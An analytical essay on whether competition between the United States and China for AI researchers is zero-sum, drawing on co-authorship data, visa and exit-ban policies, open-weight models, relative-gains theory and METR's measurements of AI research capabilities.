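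Politics may not be the main reason that researchers in China and the United States are collaborating less. Gallo and colleagues found that most of the largest producers of AI research were drifting apart from one another, including the biggest countries in Europe. *The Securitization of Science* (2026) reports that the share of Chinese papers with foreign co-authors fell between 2018 and 2022 in all 20 fields examined, including psychology, an unlikely target of export controls. One would expect such a broad decline if Chinese scientists had more good colleagues at home. Knowledge can also pass between the two countries indirectly, through France, Canada, Japan and a few others that were growing closer to both.

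*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines 106,622 papers from leading conferences. In machine learning, only 5% of pairs of co-authors worked in different countries between 2020 and 2024. The researchers speculate that worsening relations between the United States and China are to blame.

The share of co-author pairs that cross a border tends to fall as teams grow. If one of four authors works abroad, three of the six pairs cross a border (50%), but if one of ten does, only nine of 45 pairs do (20%). Team size can't fully explain the decline, because the share of machine learning papers with any foreign co-author also dropped sharply, while in computer vision it rose to 40%. But the same dataset shows companies taking part in only 11% of machine learning papers, which seems too low for a field in which Google and Microsoft are so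 active. Missing information about where authors work could explain some of both declines.

### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It gives users more than a paper does, because they get the finished product and can adapt it without repeating the training. Developers usually don't release the training data or details of the failed experiments, which someone would need to build a better model. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* describes many supposedly open models as "open in name only".

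Much of this knowledge now moves from China to America. In the Carnegie Endowment study of AI talent, Ma and Yang describe a pattern in which an American laboratory releases a leading model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model soon comes close to matching it. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere (which makes the coding tool Cursor) have used Chinese models for work such as customer assistance and coding. These companies benefit from the work of researchers in China whom they never had to recruit, and many of those researchers have probably never worked in America.

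Smalley's article covers an investigation that the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published in November 2026. The title of the announcement, the Select Committee's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), shows that they regard U.S. companies' use of Chinese models as dangerous. In their report, the committees warn that Chinese developers are offering cheap models to make foreign companies depend on them, and that replacing the models later will be slow and expensive.

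The chairmen also claim that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. They allege that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect those answers on a large scale. The phrase "much of" is imprecise, and it is hard to tell how good the Chinese models would be without distillation.

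If the chairmen are right, the second premise is even more doubtful, because some of what American models could do reached China even though the companies kept their methods secret and no researcher moved there. But distillation does not show a company how developers built the original model, and the company still needs skilled people to turn millions of that model's answers into a working model of its own.

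### Laboratories abroad and remote work

A company can also set up a laboratory where the researchers already live. ResNet came from Microsoft's laboratory in China, and ChinaTalk describes the company's arrival there as one of the first big interactions between the United States and China in AI. Microsoft has shared credit with Chinese organisations on at least 92 important papers since 2018, more than any other company, according to a count by the research-tracking company alphaXiv reported in The Star. Meta had at least 28.

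A company's foreign laboratory can pass on tacit knowledge that a paper can't, because its staff work with colleagues at headquarters and use the company's code. When they leave for local employers, as Sun and Zhang did, they take some of that experience with them. The company still owns the results and decides what to publish, so the host country may get the training without the most valuable technology.

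There is very little evidence on AI researchers who live in one country and work remotely for a laboratory in another. They could in principle share almost as much with their colleagues as people in the same office do, but companies worried about secrets have good reason to limit what remote staff can see.

### Governments and the open channels

All of these channels require someone's permission, and governments have begun to withhold it. In March 2026, the NeurIPS conference nearly excluded a large group of Chinese researchers. The Transmitter reported that the conference's new handbook linked to a US government search tool covering far more sanctions than the conference had to apply. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* named the technology company Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC among those affected.

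China's largest federation for technology professionals announced a boycott, and the organisers reversed the policy on 27 March, four days after the handbook came out, according to Baptista. NeurIPS (2026) apologised and blamed a miscommunication with its lawyers. The corrected rule, in NeurIPS's *Institutional Eligibility*, bars only people and organisations on a narrower American sanctions list, called "Specially Designated Nationals", and those who represent or are affiliated with them. The conference must still exclude this group because American law treats peer review and publishing as services.

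Other restrictions apply to models. In October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek's technology from the computer systems of federal civilian agencies, as the House Select Committee on China announced in *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order does not stop American companies or universities from downloading DeepSeek's models.

A Chinese restriction could matter more because it would apply where the models are developed. In the House Homeland Security Committee report, the two House chairmen write that Beijing has "reportedly considered" restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models. Such a rule could keep future models in China, but those that anyone can already download would be almost impossible to recall.

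## Whether competition for AI talent is zero-sum

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, as in poker. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (2008) contrasts zero-sum games with positive-sum games, in which one player's gain also benefits the others, and negative-sum games, which leave every player worse off.

Which of these best describes competition for AI researchers depends on what one counts. The table uses invented numbers for a researcher who moves from Beijing to San Francisco. She would produce 4 units of useful research a year in Beijing and 6 in San Francisco, where she has more computing power. The country she works in can use all her research, and the other can use three-quarters of it.

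| What one counts | China, before → after | United States, before → after | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers employed | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | 0 |
| Research the country can use | 4 → 4.5 | 3 → 6 | +3.5 |
| Lead over the other country in usable research | +1 → −1.5 | −1 → +1.5 | 0 |

The competition to employ any one researcher is zero-sum, because nobody can work full time in two places, but a country can end up with more research after losing a researcher. Suppose she would produce 4 units of research in China and 6 in America, and China could use three-quarters of her American work. China would then have 4.5 units if she moved, compared with 4 if she stayed. If secrecy kept China from using even two-thirds of her American work, it would have less research than if she had stayed. In either case China would lose its lead over America, and a government that cared only about rank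 would count the move as a defeat.

Shares, such as those in the Carnegie Endowment's talent study, are zero-sum because they add up to 100%. Military advantage is more relative than absolute, since better weapons help a country less if its rival's weapons have improved just as much.

### Relative gains

How much a government should mind a rival's progress is an old question in international relations. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of the realist school, wrote that insecure states considering a joint project must ask "Who will gain more?" The state that gains more might use the difference to damage or destroy the other. Joseph Grieco developed the point in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988). He argued that states don't all want to be ahead, but they all fear that others will get ahead, and he put this into a formula:

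*U* = *V* − *k*(*W* − *V*)

*V* is what a state gains from a deal, *W* is what its rival gains, and *k* is how much the state cares about the gap between them. *U* is what the deal is worth to the state overall.

If joint research brings country A 3 and country B 5, the gap is 2. When *k* is 1, the project is worth 3 − 1 × 2 = 1 to A, so A takes part. When *k* is 2, it is worth 3 − 2 × 2 = −1, so A refuses even though it would have gained 3. The threshold for *k* is 3/2.

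A's refusal doesn't make the project zero-sum. If B also has a *k* of 2, the project is worth 5 + 2 × 2 = 9 to B, and the two values still add up to 8. B can therefore offer A more and still benefit. If B gave up 0.3 of its gain, A would have 3.3 and B 4.7, and the deal would be worth 3.3 − 2 × 1.4 = 0.5 to A. Governments do make such offers. Grieco notes that in the Nordic economic talks of 1968–70, Sweden helped to attract Norway by offering most of the money for a development bank that would largely support Norwegian industry.

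The contest is close to zero-sum only when *k* is so large that a country's own gain hardly matters. *Economics for the Global Economic Order* (2023) argues that thinking about the United States and China has moved in this direction, because people have reduced a complex rivalry to which nation will lead.

Lieshout (1992) objects in *Neo-institutional realism* that Grieco leaves out what happens if the state refuses to cooperate. A country facing destruction by a common enemy will join an ally that gains far more from the alliance, because refusing would be worse. Likewise, if the United States denies a Chinese student a visa, she may take her doctorate at Tsinghua or in Toronto, so the relevant comparison is between what each country gains if she comes and what each gains if she goes elsewhere.

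A country's *k* is not fixed, either. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), an essay on a political scientist's blog, draws on Robert Powell's argument that concern for relative gains depends on the security environment. A government has good reason to worry more about a rival's progress in missile guidance than in medical imaging. It may even welcome a rival's progress in preventing accidents that would harm both. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives the example of the United States and China agreeing in November 2024 that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

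### Whether AI is a contest of two

Duncan Snidal, another political scientist, replied to the realists that concern for relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. In a simplified version of his argument, a third country, C, takes no part in the joint research and gains nothing. A's gain of 3 is still less than B's 5, but it is now more than the average gain of A's rivals, which is (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5. If A compares itself with that average, the project is worth 3 + 0.5*k*, and A should take part however large *k* is.

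This works only if A worries about C as much as about B. If C is a harmless ally, A will compare itself only with B, and the gap is 2 again. In Grieco, Powell and Snidal (1993), an exchange in the *American Political Science Review*, Grieco complained that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal offered a further proof that his result did not depend on them. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, contends that the analysis still rests on two inaccurate assumptions.

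Many players compete to employ AI researchers. *Winning the Tech Talent Competition* (Zwetsloot, 2021) reports that American companies and universities lost more than 20,000 workers to Canada between 2017 and 2019. *The Immigration Advantage in the U.S.-China Strategic Contest for STEM Talent* (Neufeld, 2024) reports that Canada later offered 10,000 places to skilled workers stuck in the American immigration queue and received 10,000 applications within a day. Few people in Washington would consider an engineer's move to Canada a national security threat.

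Military competition is much closer to a contest between two countries. About three-quarters of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's sample work in either China or the United States, and American officials don't see Canada as a military threat. Snidal's reply is therefore weakest for military research, which is also where the case for restriction is strongest.

### Immigration as an American advantage

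Neufeld and Zwetsloot both accept that the United States is competing with China, and conclude that it should let more people in. Zwetsloot projected that in 2025 China would produce 77,000 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, against 40,000 in the United States. The United States has a quarter of China's population, so it can't expect to outnumber China with domestic talent, but it can recruit from the whole world. In surveys from 2012 and 2019, nearly 60% of scientists and AI researchers abroad said they would consider moving to the United States, and only about 10% would consider China. Both surveys are now old, and many people who would consider moving may never do so.

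Zero-sum reasoning about AI talent supports open borders as much as closed ones. If one side gains whatever researchers the other loses, turning a researcher away helps the other side. Zwetsloot quotes Chinese officials and state media who seem to agree. The deputy editor of a government newspaper warned that more American work visas would pose a "huge challenge" for China.

Neufeld's best historical example is the scramble for German scientists after the Second World War. The competition for each scientist was zero-sum, but the benefit to the winning country varied widely, because a scientist's value to a country depends a lot on what that country lets the scientist do. The Americans gave their recruits autonomy, security clearances and citizenship, and several went on to run major parts of the space programme. The Soviets restricted their recruits' movements, dictated their projects, and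 moved them off advanced work by the early 1950s.

His example from recent technology is less convincing. Erdal Arikan, a Turkish graduate of MIT, could not get a visa to stay in the United States. Neufeld writes that Huawei then recruited him and that his insights helped China to dominate 5G. In fact, Arikan went home to Bilkent University in Ankara and published a new kind of error-correcting code there about two decades later. Huawei's engineers developed the code from his published work, which they could have done even if he had written it in California.

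In the Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (March 2026), Denis Simon describes a competition between two systems for training people and putting them to use, and rejects the idea of a zero-sum race for individual scientists. He argues that broad restrictions risk hurting the United States more than China, because the American system relies on foreign students to staff laboratories and teach undergraduates. Such restrictions also give China a stronger reason to build up its own universities.

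Simon is persuasive about the harm to America. He cites an MIT Technology Review analysis of the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ran from 2018 to 2022. Only 19 of its 77 cases included charges of economic espionage or theft of intellectual property, and by 2021 about a third had produced convictions. Departures of China-born scientists from the United States rose by about 75% after 2018, and two-thirds of those who left went to China. The Initiative can't explain the whole increase, because other things changed in those years too, including the onset of the pandemic and the quality of Chinese universities.

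The claim that America would lose *more* than China needs evidence about both countries, and Simon offers much less about China. He also uses the framing he rejects when he writes that China's "brain drain" was America's "brain gain". His main argument doesn't need this comparison, since a policy that weakens American research is bad for America whatever it does to China.

### The security case for restriction

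In Proclamation 10043, which he signed in May 2020, President Trump argued that the Chinese authorities use some graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to collect American intellectual property, partly to modernise China's military. The proclamation bars Chinese citizens from entering on student or exchange visas for graduate study or research if they have ties to an organisation that supports China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, which channels civilian technology to the armed forces. It exempts undergraduates. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated in 2021 that the proclamation could block 3,000 to 5,000 Chinese graduate students a year.

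The House Select Committee on China made a related case in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025). Its investigators found about 1,400 papers from a two-year period that acknowledged Pentagon funding and involved Chinese partners. More than half involved organisations connected to China's defence research and industry. Anyone can read a published paper, so the strongest form of the worry is about the tacit knowledge the Chinese partners gained by working with the Americans. Returnees carry tacit knowledge too, and anyone who argues that it is valuable to China can't easily deny that some of it could help an army.

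This argument requires only a high *k* for research with military uses and a real chance that the person or project will help the Chinese armed forces. The competition as a whole doesn't have to be zero-sum.

The size of that chance is uncertain. Neufeld cites an Institute for Defense Analyses study that found cybercrime was the most important route for stealing American trade secrets. The study found no evidence that foreign-born scientists and engineers were more likely than US-born citizens to spy on weapons systems. But that comparison covers immigrants from all countries, while the proclamation covers a much narrower group with particular ties, some of whom could pose a high risk even if the average risk among immigrants is low.

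Zwetsloot and Simon disagree less in practice than the rhetoric suggests. Zwetsloot agrees that some Chinese students may gather technology for the state, knowingly or not, and wants the government to apply the proclamation in a targeted way. Simon would judge individual projects and tighten controls in sensitive areas. They disagree mostly about how many fields count as sensitive. That is unusually hard to decide for AI, because the same training methods can improve both a chatbot and a targeting system.

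### Recent American visa policy

American policy has since become broader and less predictable. In May 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced that the government would "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those in "critical fields". Three months later, Trump said he would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

That September, Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, initially for twelve months. The payment applied to workers of every nationality who were outside the United States, but generally not to foreign graduates already there who switched from student visas. For 2026, the government also replaced the random H-1B lottery with one that favours better-paid jobs, which should help senior AI researchers and make it harder for companies to hire beginners.

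The case for the H-1B payment depends on a different zero-sum claim, that foreign workers take jobs from Americans. Zwetsloot found little support for it. Most studies of highly skilled immigrants show neutral or positive effects on domestic jobs and wages, and when foreign applications to American physics doctorates fell, universities shrank their programmes instead of admitting more Americans. A payment this large may also push recruits toward Canada or Britain, which would not help contain China.

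### China's limits on travel

China has imposed its own limits through rules that took effect on 15 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes exit bans on people whom the authorities consider a danger to industrial or technological security. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) says the bans cover people suspected of breaking export control or technology trade rules in ways that may threaten that security. The wording leaves officials plenty of discretion. The Thai site RYT9's *จีนยกระดับกฎควบคุมเดินทาง ขู่ระงับพลเมืองออกนอกประเทศสกัดเทคโนโลยีรั่วไหล* relays a Kyodo report that the rules are aimed at technology executives and engineers, including Chinese employees of foreign companies, and that it is unclear how officials will enforce them.

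Leading AI specialists in China face tighter travel limits. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino*, in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, reported in September 2026 that start-up founders and top researchers at companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba need Beijing's permission even for short private trips abroad. The restrictions now extend to their spouses and children.

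Such limits may keep current employees in China but discourage others from returning. A researcher in California who is thinking of starting a company in Beijing has to consider whether the government would let her leave again. In the 1980s, Neufeld writes, the Chinese government looked for ways to force students abroad to come home, but the approach proved unworkable and alienated them. It later adopted a slogan that promised people "the freedom to come and go". The new limits withdraw part of that promise, but they are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on returns.

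### How both countries could lose

American visa restrictions and Chinese exit bans both have the immediate effect of keeping Chinese researchers in China. In a zero-sum contest for people, that outcome can't be good for both governments, so either one of them is making a mistake or they are judging the outcome by different standards. The second seems more likely, because Washington fears that Chinese researchers will take American know-how home, while Beijing fears that they will take Chinese know-how abroad.

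Both countries could end up with less research as a result. One way this can happen is what game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each country gains 3 if both stay open and 1 if both restrict. If only one restricts, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Whatever the other country does, each does better by restricting (4 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0). Both therefore restrict and gain 1 each, when they could have gained 3.

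This plausibly describes joint work on technology with military uses, where each government would like to learn from the other without sharing anything in return. It fits ordinary doctoral students much less well. If Neufeld, Zwetsloot and Simon are right, the United States gains by admitting most of them whatever China does. In that case there would be no dilemma, and the United States could drop its broad restrictions without waiting for an agreement with China.

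### If AI does more of the research

All of these arguments assume that human researchers will remain scarce and valuable, but AI now does a growing share of their work. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled humans. In March 2025 this was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) reports that public models now manage up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that the figure is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued, it would reach 160 hours, or a working month, in roughly nine months.

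Automation could make the best researchers more valuable before it makes them less so. A researcher might spend four days a week writing code and running experiments and one day deciding what to try. If AI takes over the coding and experiments, she can spend all five days on decisions and get through five times as much research. A country that loses her then loses five times as much as before. Once AI can make the decisions as well as she can, the country loses very little if she leaves. Most of METR's evidence concerns work like coding, though METR found that models are also improving at tasks that are hard to score.

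Meta's reported offer of $250 million to one researcher suggests companies still think a few people matter a great deal. If companies stop thinking so, countries will compete more for chips and access to the strongest models. Two laboratories can't use the same chip at full capacity at once, so competition for chips would also be zero-sum, at least until factories made more.

Visa restrictions on experienced researchers affect work they could be doing this year. The effect of restricting doctoral students is harder to predict, because a student who starts an American doctorate in 2026 will probably finish around 2031, and nobody can say with much confidence what a new AI researcher will be worth by then.
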